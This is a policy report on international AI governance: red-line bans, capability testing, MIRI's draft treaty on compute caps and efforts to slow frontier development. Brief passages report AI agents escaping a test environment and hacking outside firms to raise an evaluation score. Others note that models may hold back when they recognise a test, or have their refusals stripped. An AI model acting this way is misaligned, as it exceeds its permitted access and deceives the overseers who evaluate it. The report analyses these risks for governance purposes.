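| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions |
| Role of people | Control | Involvement |
| Left undefined | What counts as control | What counts as major, and as involvement |

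The wording of a ban would matter in practice. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. Using AI to aim those guns would violate a ban on AI making any military decision, but not a ban on AI launching major operations. An officer could also send a swarm of drones into battle and leave them to choose targets for a week, with a human involved in the launch but not in most of the killing.

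The two governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar noted. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommended.

### What scientists and campaigners want to ban

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and several senior Chinese researchers. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

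The call does not specify any red lines. Its organisers list ten examples separately but endorse none of them. When a critic asked what the lines were, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers, replied that the exact wording had to come from negotiation, and conceded that some proposed red lines were useless and others might do harm.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a shorter list. Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University were among those who met in Beijing in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Their statement proposed that no AI system should:

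- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself;
- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

At their next meeting, in Venice that September, the scientists called for a safety assurance framework, independent audits and research into verification (IDAIS, 2024). Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the dialogues' statements when making policy. His remark comes from the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

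Most of the proposals fall into two kinds. A ban on use limits what people may do with a system, while a ban on capability limits what the system may be able to do. The table sorts the Global Call's ten examples this way:

| Proposed ban | Kind | What an enforcer would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | Use | Who can give the order |
| Killing without meaningful human control | Use | What the operator decided |
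| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Use | What the authorities do with the system |
| Posing as a human | Use | Whether the operator tells users |
| Sexual images or manipulation of children | Use | What the system produces and for whom |
| Mass manipulation by superhuman persuaders | Both | How persuasive the system is, and who uses it on whom |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Capability | How much the system helps |
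| Unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | Whether the system can do it |
| Uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt infrastructure | Capability | Which defences the agents can defeat |
| Systems that nobody can switch off | Capability | Whether shutdown works after people lose control |

### Where governments agree

Scientists and campaigners wrote these lists, so the lists are weak evidence of what governments would sign. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) is more direct evidence. It identifies four dangers that worry governments with very different political systems: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape control. The last is the most disputed. Rules on which systems deserve special attention are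 also converging. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards committee both use roughly 10^26 FLOP as a reference point, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a comparable threshold.

Governments can share a worry without being ready to ban anything. Some of the article's examples also come from outside government, including the Emirati company G42 and a laboratory in Shanghai. The article first appeared in Forbes and promotes a Strategic Foresight Group report that calls for a global compact on these same four risks.

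The University of Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project looked for agreement in 714 policy documents from international organisations, including the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. The researchers found broad alignment on approaches to regulation, innovation and implementation, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which supports the project. But international organisations often negotiate a text until every member can accept it, which hides disagreement, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor NATO. Alignment on approaches also doesn't amount to agreement on bans. The project recommends cooperation in five areas: cybersecurity, farming, education, environmental monitoring and health care. Of these, only cybersecurity comes close to a proposed red line.

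The Global Call's organisers report that the same six dangers came up in each of their workshops. Four match items on the Geneva article's list, and the other two are autonomous weapons and children's safety. The organisers name officials from the European Union and seven countries as participants, but none from the American or Chinese governments.

The results of a 2026 United Nations consultation are less encouraging. The consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments may still agree about a few extreme dangers, but many would rather spend their negotiating time on capacity-building.

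### Why a ban on capability needs a test

A government that promises not to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons can keep that promise by issuing orders. Orders aren't enough to keep a promise about AI capabilities, because developers often don't know what a system can do until they test it. A company might train a model on biology papers to speed up drug research and later find that it has unintentionally crossed the agreed limit, because the model can also fix mistakes in growing a pathogen.

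Enforcing such a ban therefore requires a test that reveals the ability, a threshold, and an outside examiner to apply them. The threshold is necessary because help comes in degrees, and even a good textbook provides some. The examiner must come from outside because the developer may lose a great deal of money if its model fails.

According to IDAIS, the scientists in Beijing wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Nobody can yet do this reliably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk as subjects for research. For example, testers can put a model in a sealed network and see whether it copies itself to another machine. If it doesn't,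 it may still be able to, because the testers may have given it poor tools or it may have recognised the test and held back.

### From a slogan to a clause

Almost any government would accept the slogan "AI must not help people make biological weapons", but turning it into a clause takes at least five decisions. The numbers here are illustrative.

The drafters first choose which systems to cover. They might choose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer can easily calculate a model's training compute, but this rule would not cover a small model built specially for biology.

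Officials then need a test that doesn't involve making a weapon. They could recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and give them harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as growing a safe virus. Half would use only the internet and half would also use the model. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

Suppose the clause sets the threshold at 10 percentage points, forbidding any model that raises the success rate by more than that. In the trial, 10 of the 100 people with only the internet succeed, compared with 25 of the 100 with the model. The estimated effect is 15 points, but with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects consistent with the results) runs from about 5 to 25. The true effect could be on either side of the threshold, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof.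 The model fails if the developer must show that the effect is no more than 10 points, but passes if the regulator must show that it is more than 10.

The drafters also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, can often remove the refusals. It would make sense to test downloadable models without safeguards, and to test other models with safeguards on while experts try to get around them.

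Finally, someone must run the test and have the power to block a release. The finished clause might read:

> Each party shall prohibit the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until its developer proves to the national testing body, by the agreed method, that the model does not raise the success rate of untrained people by more than 10 percentage points. If the developer intends to publish the weights, the testing body shall remove the model's safeguards before the test.

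A leader would find this much harder to defend at home than the slogan, because it is now a regulatory scheme. It also conflicts with current American policy. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and rejects mandatory licensing. A laboratory trial could easily take longer than 30 days. Governments could save time by screening models with written questions and running trials only on the strongest. Each government would still depend on the other's testing body unless it could inspect that body's work.

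### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to make biological weapons, so a clause on AI models would mainly restrict private groups. Rivals should find that easier to accept than limits on each other. In May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The United States and China both voted for a precedent, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which passed unanimously in 2004 and requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands.

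Joint action achieves more than separate action because a group blocked by an American model can try a Chinese one. Suppose American developers block 90 per cent of dangerous requests, Chinese developers block 20 per cent, and a group tries one model from each country. If the two attempts are independent, the group gets help 82 per cent of the time. Raising the American rate to 99 per cent would reduce the group's chance of getting help only to about 80 per cent, while raising the Chinese rate to 90 per cent instead would reduce it to 19 per cent.

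The United States and China may disagree about who counts as a terrorist. The United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, but China still treats it as a terrorist threat. The two governments could avoid the dispute by limiting what models will do for any user. But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of powerful models, and no one can screen who downloads them. A strict protocol would have to restrict publication, which could hurt Chinese companies more than American companies that keep their weights private.

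### Bans on what nobody meant to do

A sceptic could say that states ban only what they never intended to do. The Lima understanding supports this view. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said that nobody had been about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). States gain little from breaking a red line, which makes it easy to enforce but also suggests that most of them would have respected it anyway.

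Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere", and that the long-term danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to agree on anything. This answer defends the understanding only as a first step, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry it out.

A stronger reply is that intentions change. Liao told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If one side speeds up, the other will feel pressure to follow, and a government that does not want to automate today may want to in ten years. A public promise made while it requires little sacrifice would give officials who oppose automation a commitment to cite.

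There is also some evidence that Beijing had to overcome an objection before making the promise. A few months earlier, China had refused to sign a deal reached in Seoul against using AI in nuclear launches, although it may have objected to other parts of that document. When a reporter reminded Sullivan of the refusal, he would not explain the change, and said only that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside in 2023 and had it now.

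The sceptic's argument is weakest against bans on capabilities. No government wants an AI system that spreads from machine to machine without permission, but a company could build one while trying to make a better programming assistant. A ban would be useful if it made governments test for this ability before release, because without a test the company would know no more about its model than before the ban.

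## The case for verified limits on development

Supporters of verified limits argue that an agreement has to cover the building of powerful AI systems as well as their use. An incident channel is for reporting what has already gone wrong, and a ban on use works only if operators can control their systems. Neither would help much if a developer trained a system it couldn't control. On this view, an agreement without a verified limit on development fails the sufficiency test because it leaves the main danger in place.

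The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 gives the argument some support. OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This happened during a test, so a rule about which models companies may release might not have prevented it. The breach is good evidence that a system can do damage during a developer's own testing, but much weaker evidence that one could threaten humanity, because the agents were only trying to improve their score.

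People who want limits disagree about how strict those limits should be. Some want a halt until developers can safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, collected more than 50,000 signatures for such a prohibition. The signatories would lift it only once there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely. Others want companies and governments to coordinate a slower pace of development.

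### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team published a draft treaty of fifteen articles in November 2025 and later revised it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a common expert estimate that AI has roughly a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. They argue that no government accepts that much risk from any other technology.

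Scher and colleagues also think that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. Engineers cannot read a system's goals from the internal numbers that training adjusts, or edit those numbers to give it new goals. They offer this as a general reason for worry and say they do not fully defend it. Much of the disagreement about a halt is over whether developers will solve alignment without one. Someone who expects them to solve it by trial and error, as engineers have fixed most other faults, will find the treaty far too burdensome.

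Under Article I, each state promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other states would join them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably gain a couple of years.

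Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council decides by consensus and oversees a technical body that tracks chips, reviews training plans and updates the rules. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Consensus also gives each founding member a veto over action against itself. A member state may ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but the whole Council has to agree, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues model the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft relies instead on each country's intelligence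 services and on the suspicion that a refusal would arouse.

### The compute thresholds

Articles II and IV set these limits:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only listed techniques and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
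| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold and a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP that South Korean and Chinese rule-makers use as a reference point. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Companies could keep running those models but could not train successors on the same scale. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a cap below what states already have, as it obliged its members to scrap dozens of large warships. The technical body could exempt larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine, but either Council member could veto an exemption.

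Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. The treaty would limit computation instead, which would forbid many systems that would have been harmless.

### What sixteen chips can do

Governments can enforce a cap on computation only if they know where the chips are. Article V therefore covers any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chips that the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely. Article VI extends the tracking to new chips as they leave the factory, and Article VII requires operators to switch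 off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify.

The limit of 16 makes a forbidden run impractically slow on hardware that nobody monitors. In training, an H100 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 40 per cent of its top speed with 16-bit numbers. For 16 chips:

- 16 × 4 × 10^14 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second
- 6.4 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP per day
- 10^24 ÷ (5.5 × 10^20) ≈ 1,800 days, or about five years

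Scher and colleagues arrive at two years. They assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, and gets 50 per cent of its top speed. On their more cautious assumptions, larger clusters reach the thresholds quickly:

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering all clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
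| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |

Starting with the biggest clusters makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. But this leaves the smallest clusters until last, and one with 99 chips that stayed hidden until the end of the second year could complete six forbidden runs in a row. Article V gives governments only 120 days to find every covered cluster, a deadline that Scher and colleagues' own schedule implies is unrealistic for the smallest ones. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the owners of those chips have good reason not to declare them.

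The bottom row shows that a government could also break out quickly by expelling the inspectors. With a data centre of 100,000 chips, it could pass the cap in about three hours and finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might make such a breakout take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would take away AI services people already use, and because they think other states would have enough warning to intervene.

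### Why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. They improve the design of their systems, choose better data and waste fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After *t* years, matching a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would need only 10^24 ÷ 3^*t*. Using the slower of the two speeds for 16 chips, the cap would decay like this:

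| Years of progress | FLOP needed to match today's 10^24 run | Time on 16 chips | What a legal 10^24 run would be worth in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months | 3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months | 9 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 weeks | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week | 2.4 × 10^26 |

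After about four years and two months, the forbidden system would need less than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could train it legally without telling anyone. Someone with 16 hidden chips would finish soonest by waiting about 18 months for better algorithms and then training for 11 months. That adds up to about 29 months, half as long as if they started training today.

Progress might also be faster than the estimate. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year, the gap between the two thresholds would close in two years. Progress can come in jumps, too. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. A jump like that would give governments little warning that their thresholds had become too high. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation, and a cap based on today's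 methods would then hardly constrain it.

Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds every year, which the draft allows. This would work only for a while, because the thresholds would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

### Restricting research

They therefore propose to restrict the research itself, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. Article VIII covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, more efficient AI chips and advances in chip manufacturing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. States would have to stop prohibited research at home and could not fund, teach or publish it anywhere else.

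The number of people involved may be small enough for this to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier systems. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the United States and its partners did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. The legal position is less promising. Since 1946, American law has automatically treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret, even when a private citizen works it out, but the courts have never settled whether that violates the constitutional right to free speech.

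Permitted research would also be hard to distinguish from restricted research. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model may have found a method that works for any model. The treaty's technical body would decide such cases, sometimes after the team already knew the result.

The draft would also let companies keep running existing models, which has become a more pressing problem since Scher and colleagues wrote it. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves, so running them would be safe. By July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to an open letter by their employees. If the companies are right, a halt on training would leave them with automated researchers that could go on improving algorithms. Governments would then have to monitor what people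 use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues accept would be harder and more intrusive than monitoring training.

### States that stay out

The treaty has to deal with states that refuse to join, because one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be enough for a catastrophe. Its main tool is to deny them hardware. Under Articles I and VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to outsiders. This would matter because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also wear out, so an outsider's stock would shrink.

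MIRI would combine this with rewards for joining, such as access to the coalition's computers and help paying for monitoring. States that stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans and bans on importing their AI services. Article XII permits sabotage or military strikes, as a last resort, against anyone close to building superintelligence. A member can leave after 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards.

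MIRI wants at least as many states to adhere to the treaty as to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a state that leaves. But North Korea still built nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without ever joining. The world has survived those four failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure of an AI treaty, so matching the nuclear treaty's record would not be enough. The best reply is that advanced chips may be harder to make in secret than a bomb, since North Korea built its bomb with far less outside help than a chip factory needs.

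### Introducing the treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. They describe one possible route, as a scenario and not a recommendation. It begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country would also start tracking its own chips.

The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 fits this stage, but the published terms do not include advance notice of training runs or yearly reports. The governments would next negotiate a cap and jointly test ways to check it, and the treaty would take effect only after that. The last two stages cover the research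 needed to make superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

No government would have to limit training until the treaty took effect. By the paper's own standard, the earlier steps are useful mainly as preparation, and they would not reduce the greatest danger if the talks stalled.

### Asking for a brake

Many people inside the AI companies want something less drastic. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signatories soon reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

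The employees asked the American government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder, they want to be able to slow development if necessary, and they disagree among themselves about much else. Their reasoning follows the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

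The statement leaves the hardest decisions to others, with no threshold, no event that would trigger a slowdown and no body to order one. It also does not mention China by name. These omissions help explain how so many competitors could sign it. Fortune (2026) noted the long-standing fear that a pause would give China an advantage, and reported that some experts favour mutual, verified constraints like those in nuclear arms control. Those experts are asking for a treaty, which goes further than the employees' request for the means to make one possible.

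Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement and published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. An ANI news agency report, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), listed his three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

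A company can let evaluators in without any government's help, but the part of Amodei's plan that brings Chinese competitors into a slowdown depends on Washington and Beijing. Agreeing to admit evaluators also doesn't commit a company to stop when they find something alarming, and none of the three steps settles what pace of development is too fast.

In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three American state AI safety laws called on the leading laboratories to coordinate the pace of AI development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. An arrangement among American companies could start sooner than a treaty, but Chinese developers would be free to ignore it.

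Coordinating the pace of AI development would require many of the same measurements as halting it. Governments could, for example, freeze the size of the largest training runs. Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024 that training computation for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grows fourfold while algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows twelvefold. A freeze would leave only the threefold improvement from algorithms, so what is now a year's progress would take about two and a quarter years. The slowdown might be greater, because better algorithms partly depend on large experiments. A cap without research restrictions would slow development without halting it, which would suit someone who wants time to prepare but would not satisfy MIRI.

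### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their treaty. People would go without useful AI systems that companies would have built. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose commercial and military secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. These losses could continue for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last much longer in case alignment proves very difficult.

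The halt would not end automatically once the alignment problem was solved. The proposal is to lift restrictions after alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and governments have dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power. Since any amendment needs consensus on the Council, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after most experts thought them unnecessary.

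The treaty would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres and researchers, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This reply is in some tension with the rest of their case, because it depends on developers solving alignment, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely without a halt. The argument should therefore appeal most to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI but worry about who will control it.

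### Is a halt politically impossible?

The obvious objection is that neither government would sign, since the treaty would require both to stop the work in which they are competing. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. MIRI answers that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss, a surge of public support or better understanding of the danger among policymakers could quickly change governments' minds.

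The events of 2026 partly support this. Axios reported that the Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause its own training. Altman, a leading proponent of rapid AI development, then said that the industry might have to pace itself while society adapted. The Trump administration also proved willing to restrain American companies. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its models.

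But those restrictions were on releasing models, and Washington and Beijing have so far responded to the year's alarms with an incident channel and some undefined guardrails. These measures fall far short of shutting down frontier training. Rapid shifts in opinion can also reverse, which matters more for a treaty meant to last decades than for a hotline.

If governments agree to a halt only after a frightening incident, chips will probably be more widespread by then, algorithms more efficient and existing models better at research. Each of these changes would make the MIRI treaty harder to enforce. Governments could reduce that difficulty by starting to track chips and test verification methods before they decide whether to limit anything. MIRI puts this work in the early stages of its plan, and the employees asked Washington to support something similar.

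## The case for starting with willing states

A group of governments could agree on rules for AI without waiting for the United States and China. The MIRI treaty would start with those two countries and bring in others later. Supporters of a coalition would start with whichever states are ready, and expect it to gain influence over the rest. Members might agree on safety standards and make trade conditional on meeting them, or pool their money to build an advanced AI system. China has instead founded an organisation that attracts members by offering training and technology.

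### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, a forum of major economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to negotiate an agreement on AI. He first described the plan in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Burnham said Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its technical expertise and its relationships with the European Union, the United States and China.

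On 30 November Andy Burnham gave a parliamentary committee four principles for what he hopes will become the Manchester Compact. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents, and independent experts should assess how well they manage those risks. The technology should benefit the public. Burnham wants leaders to agree the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The reporting duty could have shortened the delay after the Medicare breach if it had required developers to tell the affected country.

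Politico, as relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr, reported that the compact was still a proposal by 4 December and that few people knew what form it would take. British officials planned to promote the principles privately at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, where they expected no separate session on technology. Some people in the government favour starting with technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. Formal international regulation would follow, and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both.

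Burnham has said the world cannot wait until the November 2027 summit to act, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. But Andrew Strait, who worked on societal resilience at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years. The British government is also putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it cannot yet show other countries a working example.

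*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to ask G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Since the G20 normally works by consensus, either power could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. The British government has also talked of a regulatory "coalition of the willing" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). A coalition could go ahead without the United States and China, but it would leave out most frontier developers.

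Britain already has some of the cooperation that such a coalition would need. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said other countries wanted to learn from its work. She named France, Germany and Canada as "middle powers" that Britain would cooperate with, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI also has an agreement with its Australian counterpart, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. These arrangements help members understand a dangerous model but do not give anyone the power to stop its release.

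### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to pressure states that ignore common standards. An international body would certify countries whose regulators enforce minimum safety rules. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other things needed to build AI. The proposal does not cover military AI.

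Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also assesses foreign regulators against those standards itself, and if a country's regulator fails, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to American airports. The airlines then have a commercial reason to press their government for a better regulator.

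For AI, the pressure would come from exporters. Suppose a car company uses a design program trained in an uncertified country. It could no longer sell cars designed with that program in certified markets, so it would have to switch programs or persuade that country's government to seek certification. Customs officers would find this hard to enforce, because a car looks the same whichever program helped to design it. They would depend on company records and on auditors who can read them.

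Judit Bayer, a specialist in media law, doubts that standards alone are enough. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) argues that an international body can compel cooperation only if it controls a bottleneck. The organisation that manages internet domain names, for example, can make a website's address stop working. AI has no equivalent, so she suggests creating one in law. Companies that let other programs connect to their most capable models would have to sign a contract accepting basic standards, and governments could cut off access for those that broke them. She wants the European Union to begin the process, with all the major powers eventually joining the new body. The scheme would work best for models that companies run on their own servers, and much less well for those whose weights anyone can download and run privately.

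### A shared laboratory

Other proposals would have willing states build frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that what it calls AI bridge powers develop frontier models together. These are countries with substantial talent and computing resources but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Without such a project, they can buy American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them, or limit their use of AI and fall behind.

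The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 showed the danger of dependence. They cut off people who were not US nationals for about 18 days, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. A hospital or ministry abroad that relied on those models would have had to find a replacement at once.

Much of the case for pooling resources is about cost. A country's bill for running a model grows with the number of people using it, but training costs the same however many countries share the result. Abecassis and colleagues extend past trends to estimate the price of the largest projects:

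| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

They warn that the method has serious limitations, and the real figures could be much higher. Dario Amodei, for instance, predicted that training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2026. The estimates also exclude researchers' pay and cover only one run and one cluster. A leading company may undertake several such projects a year, so keeping up would cost more than the price of a single run.

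The bridge powers also start far behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans five large data centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. They would greatly increase Europe's capacity, but Abecassis and colleagues assume that Europe could keep buying advanced hardware. American companies sell much of that hardware, so a partnership meant to reduce dependence on the United States would still need American permission to expand.

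The figures for talent look better. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from other countries. Abecassis and colleagues think a well-funded project with a responsible purpose could "call home" many of them. But the 87 include people who have already moved to the United States, and some may come from countries that would not join. Citations also accumulate over a career, so they are a poor measure of who can train a frontier model today.

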